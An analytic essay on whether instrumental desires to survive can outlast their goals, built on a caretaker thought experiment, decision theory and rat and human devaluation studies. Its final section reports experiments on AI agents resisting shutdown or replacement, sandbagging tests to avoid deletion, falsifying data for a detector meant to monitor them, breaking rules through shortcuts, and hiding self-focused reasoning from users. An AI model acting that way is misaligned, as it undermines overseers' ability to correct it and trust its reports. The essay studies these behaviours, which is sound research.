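Suppose a caretaker has to choose between two options. If she chooses X, she survives and the catalogue has a 0.5 chance of being completed. If she chooses Y, she doesn't survive, but the catalogue has a 0.6 chance.

| | Catalogue | Separate value for survival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, counting only the catalogue | 5 | – | 5 |
| Y, counting only the catalogue | 6 | – | 6 |
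| X, adding survival | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Y, adding survival | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Y is better if we count only the catalogue, but X is better if we add 7 for survival. The second calculation is right for Fiona, who wants both the catalogue and her survival for their own sake. She would give up her life only if this raised the catalogue's chances by more than 0.7. For example, if the catalogue's chances were 0.1 under X and 0.9 under Y, she would choose Y, which would score 9 to X's 8.

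For the other four caretakers, adding the 7 is double counting, because the 0.5 already includes anything their survival would do for the catalogue. LessWrong's *Terminal vs instrumental* gives the same warning about adding up all the instrumental values in a chain of events. The 7 was also calculated from chances of 0.9 and 0.2, which no longer apply in this choice.

A derived desire could still have a value of its own in an agent's calculations. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how this could work in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from numerical rewards. Designers first assign a number to each state the program can be in. They can then add an extra reward for each move, equal to the new state's number minus the old state's, without changing which policies are best. Other kinds of extra reward may lead the program to choose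 worse policies.

Suppose we assign 7 to being alive and at work, and 0 to everything else. If the caretaker chooses Y, she loses 7 when she dies. If she chooses X, she loses 7 when the project ends and she stops work. The totals are 5 − 7 = −2 for X and 6 − 7 = −1 for Y, so Y is still better. She loses the 7 whichever option she takes, but the mistaken calculation assumes that she keeps it.

A perfect reasoner would not make this mistake, but an imperfect Stella easily could. Her desire to live is a state with its own strength, so it might push her towards X even though her goal favours Y. According to *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, instrumental value is only a shortcut for computing plans, and an agent should discard it where it stops working. For example, someone who wants to get into a car to drive to the supermarket doesn't rip the door off with a steam shovel. A stored desire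 to live is a good shortcut for dealing with ceilings and lorries, because staying alive nearly always helps the catalogue, but it favours the wrong option in the choice between X and Y.

Connie has no second desire favouring X, though she could still make the mistake on paper. Tessa just compares 0.5 with 0.6. Paula has no 7 to add, but she may choose X because she plans to stay alive until the catalogue is finished and so doesn't consider Y. We could distinguish her from Stella by raising Y's chance to 1. If Stella still adds the 7, she prefers X by 12 to 10, whereas Paula would probably reconsider her plan after such a large change.

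### When the caretakers reason imperfectly

Three other kinds of imperfection separate the caretakers.

**A plan that outlasts a small change in the evidence.** Moving out from under the crack again means closing the store for a month, which leaves the catalogue with a 0.8 chance. On Monday, the backup's chance is 0.79, so all five decide to move on Wednesday. On Tuesday, the backup does well on a test and her chance rises to 0.81. Tessa compares her options again and stays. Connie and Stella also stay, if they take in the news. Paula moves as planned, because the change is too small to make her reconsider.

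The catalogue loses one percentage point if Paula keeps her plan, but keeping it isn't obviously irrational. Mintoff describes someone who intends to mow a lawn even though mowing it had not been worth the effort. We wouldn't usually call him irrational for mowing it because he intended to. Sticking to her plans also saves Paula time.

Suppose the store is fumigating its basement with a deadly gas, and each caretaker has an errand there. They all know that the gas is deadly and that the catalogue depends on them, but they are busy and don't connect these two facts. Fiona stays out because she wants to live. Stella stays out for the same reason, if she still has the desire to live that she acquired when she saw the crack.

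Stich's account of practical reasoning in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006) fits Stella's case. Once she has a derived desire to live, it can combine with her belief about the gas to produce a further desire, even if she doesn't think about the catalogue again.

Connie may go into the basement, because she has no desire to live unless she connects her goal with her belief. Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, holds that if she can make this connection but doesn't, the failure is her fault. But if her mind has stored the connection between her survival and the catalogue since she saw the crack, she will stay out, as Stella does. Paula also stays out, because she has a general plan to stay alive. Tessa stays out only if she remembers to include the gas when she compares her options.

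Fiona is the most reliable of the five at staying alive, because her desire to live doesn't depend on any such connection. Stich discusses a similar argument by Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, who think that natural selection probably gave parents a final desire for their children's welfare. Parents who cared only about their own pleasure and pain would look after a child only if the child's troubles made them feel bad, and this link might sometimes fail. Stich isn't convinced by this part of their case, because evolution has relied on imperfect links for many important purposes, such as the link between believing that one is in danger and feeling afraid. So the fact that a final desire to live would be more reliable is only weak evidence that evolution gave us one.

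**A lingering desire.** The caretakers finish the catalogue at noon. When plaster starts to fall at two o'clock, Stella may still want to get away from it because her desire to live hasn't yet faded. Paula's general plan ended at noon, but she may have forgotten to cancel a more specific policy of leaving any room where plaster is falling. We can tell them apart by sending them on an errand to the basement while the gas is still there, because Stella's desire covers any danger she recognises, while Paula's policy covers only falling plaster.

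The table shows what each caretaker would do if she had the imperfection that her view makes possible:

| | After the backup's test | Gas, with the link unnoticed | Plaster, after finishing | Gas, after finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona | Moves | Stays out | Moves | Stays out |
| Connie | Stays | May go in | Stays | Goes in |
| Stella | Stays, once she takes in the news | Stays out | May move | May stay out |
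| Tessa | Stays | Depends on whether she considers the gas | Stays | Goes in |
| Paula | Moves | Stays out | May move | Goes in |

Fiona wants something the other four don't, so her choices differ from theirs even when everyone reasons perfectly. The other four choose differently from one another only when they make mistakes or skip some of the reasoning. If they always worked out what was best for the catalogue from their current beliefs, they would all make the same choices, however their minds stored the result.

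### Can a perfect agent be bound by a plan?

This pattern may have an exception. Gallow describes two theories of how a rational agent should make a series of decisions. On the orthodox theory, *sophisticated choice*, the agent predicts what it will be rational for her to do later and uses that prediction to decide what to do now. On *resolute choice*, she picks the best overall plan and sticks to it, even if doing so stops being the best option along the way.

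In Gallow's example, Sia wants only paperclips. Yesterday, people who had studied her program predicted whether she would give them one paperclip at the end of today's game. If they predicted she would, they gave her 100. Their predictions are never wrong. Before the game ends, they will tell her what they predicted unless she gives them 90 paperclips. Gallow assumes she is an evidential decision theorist, so she treats her choice as evidence about the prediction.

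A sophisticated Sia realises that if she hears the prediction, she will keep the last paperclip, because giving it away would then give her no new evidence about the 100. But if she is going to keep it, they will have predicted this, and she will have received nothing. So she pays the 90 to avoid hearing the prediction, gives away the last paperclip, and ends up with 100 − 91 = 9. A resolute Sia doesn't pay the 90, gives away one paperclip at the end as she had planned, and ends up with 99.

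If resolute choice is rational, Paula and Tessa could act differently even if both were perfectly rational, just because Paula had made a plan. So the claim that the four caretakers differ only because they are imperfect holds only if the orthodox theory is correct or they never face a choice like Sia's.

### Could other beliefs and desires explain the same choices?

A sceptic might object that we can explain any choice in more than one way. If a caretaker moves her desk after finishing the catalogue, she may have a final desire to live, or she may just like sitting by the window. Gallow's results support this objection. He proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, each is more rational than the other under infinitely many possible sets of desires.

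Different beliefs can also explain a choice. Someone who cares only about the catalogue will choose X over Y if she thinks Y really gives it only a 0.4 chance.

The objection shows that one choice can't settle what an agent wants, but these explanations make different predictions about other choices. If the caretaker likes the window, she should move there even when there is no crack. If she doubts Y's chances, she should still choose X when choosing for a colleague who has taken her place at the same desk. Fiona should choose Y for the colleague, because her own life is no longer at stake.

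The extra reward that Ng and colleagues described, which works like a loan, is the only kind designers could add that leaves the best policies unchanged whatever effects the program's actions have. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this remains true even if we know certain things about those effects. So if an agent always chose optimally and we knew its beliefs, we could in principle detect any other kind of extra reward for survival by varying its situation enough. A sceptic could still invent a new desire to explain each choice after it happened, but these desires would not help predict the next choice.

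The objection is much stronger against attempts to tell Connie, Stella, Tessa and Paula apart. If they are perfect reasoners in the orthodox sense, no choice can distinguish them, and we would have to look at how their minds work. If they are imperfect, the sceptic can also attribute differences in their choices to different mistakes. Ward and colleagues face a related problem. They show that their definition of intention in terms of an agent's beliefs and utility matches a purely behavioural one if the agent is "robustly optimal" and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. Without such an assumption, an agent's behaviour is a less reliable guide to its reasons for acting.

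A caretaker who puts on her hard hat an hour after finishing the catalogue might have a lingering desire to live, but she might also be following a habit or a forgotten policy, or suspect that she missed a packet. We can check for the suspicion by asking her to bet on whether the catalogue is complete. If she bets heavily that it is and then refuses to go into the basement because of the gas, which she has never encountered before, a habit of putting on a hat doesn't explain her refusal. She might still have a final desire to live, like Fiona. To rule that out, we would have to wait to see whether she becomes willing to go in once she has fully taken in that her work is done.

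## Evidence from animals and people that wants for means can outlast their ends

Cox doubts that people have stray desires like Stella's, and his argument from cognitive dynamics relies heavily on the claim that nobody has observed one. Yet philosophers and psychologists have long described people who go on wanting things they first wanted only as means, and experimenters have tested for decades whether rats do something similar.

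### Misers and sailors

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism*. He says that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and its worth lies in what it buys. But because people associate money with what it buys, some come to want it for itself. Their desire to have it can keep growing even as they lose interest in the things they could spend it on.

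A miser like this might have a stray desire, left over from purposes he no longer has, or he might have acquired a new final desire. We could find out by reminding him that he will never spend the money. If he then loses interest in it, his desire was stray. If he agrees and goes on counting his coins as happily as before, he wants money for its own sake. Mill clearly has the second kind of miser in mind.

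Mill also thinks that people ultimately desire nothing but happiness, so he says that money has become *part* of the miser's happiness. That would make the miser's want a realizer desire, a desire for an instance of what he ultimately wants. G. E. Moore objected in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, that Mill contradicts himself, because if people want money in itself, pleasure isn't the only thing they want. Moore seems to be right, but Cox's claim doesn't depend on it. The claim covers only people who "merely" want something as a means, and on either view the miser no longer wants money merely as a means.

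The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them, as a tree stops depending on its seed. In Allport's examples, a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up absorbed in the subject for life. A mother looks after a baby she didn't want, partly because she fears the neighbours and the law, and comes to love the child.

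The mother comes to enjoy looking after the child while the neighbours are still watching, so she gains the new motive before she loses the old ones, and her desire to do it is never without support. A defender of the constitutive view can say that she had a derived desire, gained a final desire for the same thing, and then lost the derived one. The caretaker could change in the same way. After twenty years of keeping herself alive for the sake of the catalogue, she might find that she likes being alive, and she would then be like Fiona.

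It is unclear whether Allport's principle predicts that staying alive will become a motive in its own right. William McDougall had objected to an earlier version of the idea, arguing that habits don't gain driving force as we perfect them. However well we walk or get dressed, we do it for other reasons. Allport replied that only unfinished pursuits drive us in this way. A learner is eager to drive, but an experienced driver drives mainly to get somewhere. Staying alive is never finished, so perhaps it could become such a motive, but on most days it is as automatic as getting dressed.

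Allport's animal examples are closer to stray desires. In one experiment, rats that had learned a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a short, easy one. In another, an experimenter applied collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, to rats' ears. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no irritation, but the rats were still cleaning their ears a great deal. We can't tell from either result whether the rats wanted to do these things or did them out of habit.

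### Making the food unattractive

Psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to separate purposeful actions from habits. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. The experimenter makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
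3. The rat gets another chance to press the lever, but pressing no longer delivers any food.

No food arrives in the last step, so the rat can't learn directly that pressing now brings something unpleasant. It can adjust only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. The test therefore shows whether a means loses its appeal once the animal no longer wants the end.

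Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson first reported this effect with lithium chloride in 1981. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press for sugar pellets. They then repeatedly paired the pellets with illness in one group, while a comparison group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. The first group ate fewer pellets and also pressed less when no pellets were delivered. Their pressing depended on how much they valued the food, as expected if they pressed because they wanted it.

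Longer training can change this. According to de Wit and colleagues, rats with extensive practice keep pressing for food that has lost its value. Dickinson called this "behavioural autonomy". He thought it arose because an overtrained animal no longer experiences any connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets, not because of the amount of practice as such. In support of this, rats with little training also tended to become autonomous if pressing faster hardly affected how much food they got.

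Later experiments also suggest that the amount of practice isn't what matters most. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, a lever slid into the cage to start each trial, and rats that had been sensitive to devaluation after one session rapidly became insensitive. The rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* pressed for alcohol over at least 100 sessions and still pressed less right after having some, though individual rats varied.

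Psychologists usually say that an overtrained rat presses the lever out of habit, meaning that the lever and the cage trigger the pressing and the rat isn't pressing *for* anything. Cox can accept that habits outlast their purposes, since a habit isn't a desire. Mill also noticed that people may do from habit what they no longer desire. Better evidence of a stray desire would be a rat that had lost interest in the food but still found new ways to reach the lever, such as climbing over a barrier. The errand to the gas-filled basement was a test of the same kind.

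### Rats that have to taste the food again

In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson found that even rats with little training may not adjust immediately after a reward is paired with illness. They trained thirsty rats to press for a sugar solution in a single session, then injected them with lithium chloride, either immediately or after a delay. The rats injected immediately should have connected the sugar with the illness, but they pressed less in a later test only if they had tasted the sugar again in the meantime.

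Balleine and Dickinson propose that the illness changes how the sugar will taste, and that the rat has to taste it to find out. They call this *incentive learning*. Something similar happens with hunger. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry.

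Robert Rescorla got a different result. He trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for sugar solution, and then paired one food with illness a single time. The rats did less of the action that had earned that food, even though they hadn't tasted it since.

Balleine and colleagues think the difference depends on how close the action is to the food. In Balleine and Dickinson's experiments, the rats pressed a lever and then pushed a panel to reach the sugar. When they had not tasted the sugar again, they pushed the panel less but pressed the lever as much as before. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing or pulling came immediately before the food.

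To test this explanation, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half did the reverse. After 15 sessions of working for water, the rats had one half-hour session with sugar solution. Eight of them were given lithium chloride, which made them ill, straight afterwards. The other eight were given it six hours later, when they were unlikely to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no reward available, the rats that had been made ill straight away did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first.

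In a follow-up experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the sugar, and half of them then tasted it again. Tasting it again made those rats perform the first action less often but did not affect the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the second action, which comes just before the food, depends on a Pavlovian process, like the one that makes a dog salivate at a bell, while the first depends on the value the rat has experienced the food as having.

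These results are evidence against the simple view that value passes instantly from an end to every means. But they don't clearly show that a desire for a means can outlast the desire for its end, because a rat that hasn't tasted the sugar again may still want it. That depends partly on what desires are. On an action-based theory, the rat wants the sugar, since it is still working for it. On a pleasure-based theory, it may have stopped wanting the sugar when it stopped being disposed to enjoy it, in which case its efforts have outlasted their end.

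The caretaker could be in the rat's position. Suppose she is on holiday and has lost her enthusiasm for seeds, but won't notice until she next opens a drawer. She still looks both ways before crossing the road, for the sake of the catalogue.

### People and snacks

Evidence that repetition makes people insensitive to devaluation is much weaker. The main positive result comes from Tricomi and colleagues (2009). As de Wit and colleagues describe the experiment, 31 people learned to press keys for two snacks when they saw certain patterns on a screen. Sixteen trained for one day and fifteen for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. The three-day group was more inclined to keep pressing for that snack.

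De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through longer training and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some practiced twice with each signal, and others practiced 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, but the students who had practiced more were no more likely than the others to keep pressing the pedal for that side.

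Two of the five experiments repeated Tricomi's. The table shows how much the participants' presses per second changed between training and the test:

| Experiment and training | Average presses in training | Change for the snack they still wanted | Change for the snack they had eaten | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First repeat, one day | 1,897 | +0.42 | −0.24 | 0.66 |
| First repeat, three days | 8,642 | +0.44 | −0.40 | 0.84 |
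| Second repeat, one day | 2,105 | +0.31 | −1.10 | 1.41 |
| Second repeat, three days | 11,407 | −0.26 | −1.65 | 1.39 |

If longer training had produced habits, the difference in the last column should have been much smaller after three days of training than after one. It was slightly larger in the first repeat and almost the same in the second. In the second repeat, participants who trained for three days said more often that they had pressed without having to remember to, so an action can come to feel automatic and still depend on what the person wants.

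De Wit and colleagues mention a small difference in procedure. They reminded participants every day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more snacks, whereas Tricomi and colleagues told theirs only on the first day. Tricomi's one-day group heard this on the day of the test, while the three-day group had heard it two days earlier. Perhaps the timing of the reminder, and not the amount of training, explains the original result.

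Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023), a team that included Tricomi, made a larger attempt in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain*. They tested 123 people in a brain scanner, as in the original study, in case the unusual surroundings had helped habits to form. A journal had accepted their plan before they collected the data. Longer training again failed to produce habits.

People in these experiments mostly stopped working for things they no longer wanted, as Cox would expect. But the separate-state view also allows people to update their desires, and someone who has just eaten a bowl of M&Ms will almost certainly notice that she has had enough. A desire for a means seems more likely to outlast its end when the person could easily miss that the reason for it is gone, or when she has wanted the means for years. Experiments in which people pressed keys for snacks over three days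 provide little evidence about such cases.

### Recomputing value and storing it

A learner can decide whether to press a lever in two ways. It can *recompute* the value of pressing, by predicting what pressing leads to and checking how good that is now. Or it can *store* a score for pressing, based on past rewards, and consult the score when it sees the lever. A simple rule for updating the score is:

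new score = old score + learning rate × (reward received − old score)

Suppose a pellet is worth 10 and a learner has pressed often enough for its stored score for pressing to reach 10. The pellets then turn nasty, so each is worth −10. A learner that recomputes the value of pressing gets −10 as soon as it knows this and stops, while one that relies on its stored score still values pressing at 10.

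With a learning rate of 0.2, receiving four nasty pellets would take the score from 10 to 6, 2.8, 0.24 and then −1.8, so the learner would soon stop pressing. But in the devaluation test no pellets arrive, so each press brings a reward of zero. The pellets' nastiness therefore never affects the score, which falls to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, and is still about 1 after ten presses.

Storing scores can still be worthwhile, because recomputing them takes time. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) model this trade-off and put a simulated learner through the rats' test. The learner gets a reward of 1 if it presses a lever and then goes to the food tray. They then change the food's value to −1 and compare what the learner does after moderate and extensive training.

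This explanation isn't specific to rats. Suppose engineers train a cataloguing machine by rewarding it for each finished card. Moving away from falling plaster gets a high score because the machine finishes more cards when it isn't crushed. If the store then cancels the project and stops the rewards, a machine that recomputes, as the planner did, will no longer move away once it has the new goal. A machine that relies on stored scores will keep moving away until experience lowers them, which will never happen if the engineers have switched off its learning.

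If the machine's training had included days when the catalogue was already complete, it could have learned to give moving a lower score on those days. Stored values are most likely to mislead a learner in situations that its training didn't cover.

A score attached to one action looks more like a habit than a desire to survive. But a machine can store a score for a *situation*, such as being in working order, and then look for any action it predicts will lead there. If the score outlasted the catalogue, the machine would avoid gas leaks and floods even if it had never encountered them before, as we would expect Stella to. On an action-based theory, this would be a good candidate for a stray desire to survive. On learning-based theories, whether the machine had that desire would depend on whether it treated its own survival as a reward.

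### Does the wish to live follow belief?

Experimenters can make a pellet disgusting, but they can't easily take away what someone lives for. They can instead study people who have changed, or been taught to change, their beliefs about themselves. Buddhist philosophy denies that any self lasts through a person's life. Parfit thought that a weaker connection with one's future self could make it reasonable to care less about that future. If people's wish to live depends on believing in a lasting self, those who reject that belief should fear death less.

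Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction in *Death and the Self* by comparing Tibetan Buddhist monastics with lay Tibetans, lay Bhutanese, Hindus and Westerners. The monastics denied most strongly that the self continues over time, so the researchers expected them to fear death less and be more generous. Instead, the monastics feared death more than any other group and were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that somebody else could live longer.

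This is a large-scale example of a stray desire, a wish to live that has outlasted the belief behind it, only if the monastics derived their wish to live from that belief in the first place. If the wish is more like Hume's "love of life", a final desire, there is no reason for it to disappear when they change their minds about the self. They might also accept the doctrine when asked about it without applying it to their own deaths. And since the study compared different groups, we can't tell from it whether any individual's fear had changed. Perhaps people who worry about death are more likely to enter a monastery, or monastic life makes them think about it more.

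The study does suggest that people can strongly wish to live even when they reject a belief that seems to support that wish. Arguing people out of fearing death may therefore be hard, but the study is weak evidence about the caretaker, whose wish to live comes only from the catalogue. A closer test would follow people who say they are living for one particular thing, such as finishing a book, and ask them again once they have done it. Even this test would be imperfect, because most of them would probably have found something else to live for by then.

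## Evidence from tests of self-preservation in AI agents

Researchers can't remove a person's reasons for living, but they can come close to doing so with an AI agent. They can give it a job and some tools, tell it that someone is about to shut it down, and repeat the scenario hundreds of times with one detail changed. If the agent resists only while its job is unfinished, its behaviour depends on the task, as Connie's and Tessa's does, but if it resists deletion whatever happens to the job, its behaviour depends on what will happen to the agent itself, as in Fiona's case.

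Neither result would show that the agent has desires. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* warns that no existing experiment demonstrates an animal-like survival drive, or a preference "in any deep sense".

### Deletion, restriction and a reliable backup

Zhang and colleagues built *SurvAIval*, published in November 2026, partly to separate these two patterns. In each scenario, a simulated human leaves an agent to make a decision about itself. For example, an agent that checks drug doses in a hospital pharmacy finds that its own checks are faulty, and reporting this will get it taken out of service. Another AI model then judges whether the agent resisted. Agents resisted in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes across 15 models. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

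In 12 of the scenarios, the researchers also changed one detail at a time and recorded the main reason resisting agents gave. The percentages in the table are shares of all episodes, including those without resistance.

| What the researchers changed | Agent resisted, citing its own fate | Agent resisted, citing its task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 12% |
| The agent faces restriction, not permanent deletion | 3% | 12% |
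| A reliable backup covers the work | 10% | 6% |
| The human asks for each step in turn | 10% | 6% |
| The human puts the people at risk first | 11% | 6% |
| A better successor is available | 9% | 9% |

The backup result bears on the prediction that a derived desire to live weakens when someone else can do the work. Cases citing the task fell by half, as predicted, but cases citing the agent's own fate didn't change, which is what we would expect from Fiona. The successor result is harder to interpret because the changes were small enough to be chance, and the work still had only about a 30% chance of getting done without the agent in that scenario.

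The figures in the middle column don't show that those agents have a final desire to survive, because an agent with several long-term goals, none of them about itself, could produce them too. Deletion prevents an agent from pursuing any goal later, while a restricted agent keeps its data and may return to work. The caretaker would likewise mind a month's suspension much less than death, purely for the catalogue's sake. A backup for the pharmacy doesn't protect any other goals the agent may have. To rule out this explanation, the researchers would have to guarantee that all the agent's goals would be achieved without it.

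An agent also has less reason to mention its own fate when the scenario doesn't threaten it with deletion. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents' behaviour changed too. The share of episodes in which an agent resisted and the necessary step never happened fell from 24% to 12%.

The researchers also compared pairs of scenarios that differed in whom a decision would harm. In one pair, a human asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. Agents resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. The agents didn't need to keep the memory to protect the notes, because telling the human about them would have been enough. Still, the agents' own survival looks more like a side effect here, as when the caretaker moves her desk only to save the packets.

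In another pair of tests, an agent had to mark which services to keep in a cost cut, and one service didn't qualify. Agents protected that service in 51% of episodes when it was the agent itself, and in 64% when it was an ordinary tool. The difference may be chance, so it doesn't show that agents care more about tools. But without the comparison, the 51% rate would have looked like strong evidence of self-interest.

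In two other pairs of tests, however, what would happen to the agent itself did seem to matter. Agents deliberately did badly on a short knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score changed nothing. Agents preparing data for a deception detector falsified it 21% of the time when the detector would monitor them, and 7% of the time when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. We can't tell from these results whether the agents' own fate mattered to them for its own sake.

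### Unfinished tasks and unclear instructions

An agent that resists shutdown only to finish its task should stop resisting once the task is done. Much of the evidence on this comes from an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks. They gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 early runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

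The title of their 2026 paper attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks. They also found that telling a model it would never run again made it somewhat more likely to resist, but only if it already showed some resistance. A derived desire could explain that too, since a model that will never run again can't finish anything.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, describes a version of this experiment from July 2025 that varied the instructions and the timing. They counted a model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

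| Situation | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

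OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three situations. The final row fits the prediction about completed goals, since only an agent like Fiona would still have a reason to resist. But even Fiona would resist only if she wanted to live more than she wanted to follow instructions, so a model with a weak final desire to survive might also comply with a clear instruction when it had nothing left to do. Google DeepMind's researchers accept that their results do not rule out a mild preference for survival.

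The researchers attribute the non-compliance to unclear instructions. The model had to solve the problems and also allow a shutdown that would stop it from doing so, without being told which mattered more. In a third of the non-compliant runs under the original instructions, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. With advance warning, there were fewer non-compliant runs, but this happened in 89% of them. If a model thinks the notice is part of the challenge, it may not believe that anything threatens its existence. It would then lack the belief in step 2 of the argument, and its behaviour would be weak evidence about any desire to survive, final or derived.

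But if a model takes the shutdown seriously and resists in order to finish the maths, that would count against a final desire to survive, though not against a derived one. In the comments on the post, a critic suggests that models recognise that avoiding shutdown is useful but give more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replies by distinguishing "narrow" instrumental convergence, where a model resists because shutdown would stop it doing its present task, from a general tendency to preserve itself that it acquired in training. He thinks the narrow kind, together with instruction-following, explains everything they observed. The narrow kind closely resembles the caretaker's reasoning.

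Those tests used 2025 models in an artificial setting. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of programming work. The agents could check whether a request came from an authorised operator. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time on three sets of tasks.

Failures were rarest on all three sets when the message said that the task had been cancelled. We would expect this if agents resist because of unfinished work. However, unlike four of the other five messages, the cancellation message didn't tell the agent to terminate, so it removed the threat as well as the task. On one set, the failure rate also rose from 0.3% to 1.2% late in the recordings, and more of these agents said they had nearly finished.

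Unclear instructions also raised failure rates here. When agents could not check who had sent the request, the failure rate of one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, rose from 11.7% to 47.5% on one set of tasks. Biyani and colleagues note that they tested only goals given in the agents' instructions. A model that had acquired a goal in training might behave differently.

### Judging a successor

An agent that cares only about the work should favor a better replacement. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to judge the same software upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The replacement always had a better average score, by up to five percentage points. They counted a case as self-preservation only if the model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system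 and replacing it when it played the replacement.

Of the 23 models, 13 reversed their verdict in this way in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Caution about upgrades can't explain the reversals, because a cautious model would be cautious in both roles.

It is less clear that the models were protecting themselves. The reversals were most common when the replacement was less than two points better. With such small gaps, models that judged the upgrade as neutral outsiders often recommended keeping the old system too. When they did, the would-be replacement's recommendation was the unusual one. A model that argues for whichever side the prompt gives it would also reverse its verdict. However, the neutral verdicts generally agreed better with the replacement's, especially for the models with the most reversals,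 which suggests that most of the bias came from the systems facing replacement.

When the researchers described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old system (the same model with some further training), reversals fell from 76.6% to 67.9% in one Qwen model and from 33.2% to 16.7% in its reasoning version. This fits Bostrom's suggestion that an artificial agent might care more about continuity with its successor than about a particular implementation. But an agent that cared only about the work might also prefer a fine-tuned version, because it would be easier to switch to.

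Migliarini and colleagues then used real model names and published scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude scored higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any challenger, including some with lower scores. A low rate of reversals can therefore come from excessive deference rather than from caring about the work.

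### Shortcuts that make a difference

An agent that wants something only as a means to a goal should want it more when it helps more with that goal. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested something close to this with ten models and seven workplace tasks. Each task had an official route and a shortcut, such as taking money from another team's budget, that usually broke a rule. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

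Agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official route was open and in 37 of 210 when that route was blocked. This is roughly what the formula for derived strength predicts. Agents finished almost 99% of the tasks when the official route was open, so the shortcut barely improved their chances of finishing, but they usually needed it when the route was blocked. Where the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless reduced its use by 7.6 percentage points.

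Adding an existential threat to a task with high stakes changed the rate by only half a point. That seems to count against a strong final desire to survive and to conflict with the effect of deletion in *SurvAIval*. The choice of models may explain part of the conflict. Gemini 3.1 Pro and another Gemini model took two-thirds of the shortcuts. In *SurvAIval*, replacing deletion with restriction barely changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour but cut Claude Haiku 5.5's rate of successful resistance by 39 points.

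Many of the shortcuts also had nothing to do with keeping an agent running, so the study is better evidence that agents respond to useful means in general than that they act to survive. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their benchmark records models' behavior, not their hidden goals.

### Stated reasons and role-play

*SurvAIval* separates concern for the task from concern for the agent's own fate using the reasons agents gave, which may not have caused their behaviour. For three models, the researchers could compare these reasons with the model's written reasoning, which the human in the scenario didn't see. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b resisted in 79 of these episodes. In 35 of them it reasoned mainly about its own survival, but it told the human so in only 17 of the 35. For this model, at least, counting stated reasons understates how often its own fate came up in its reasoning.

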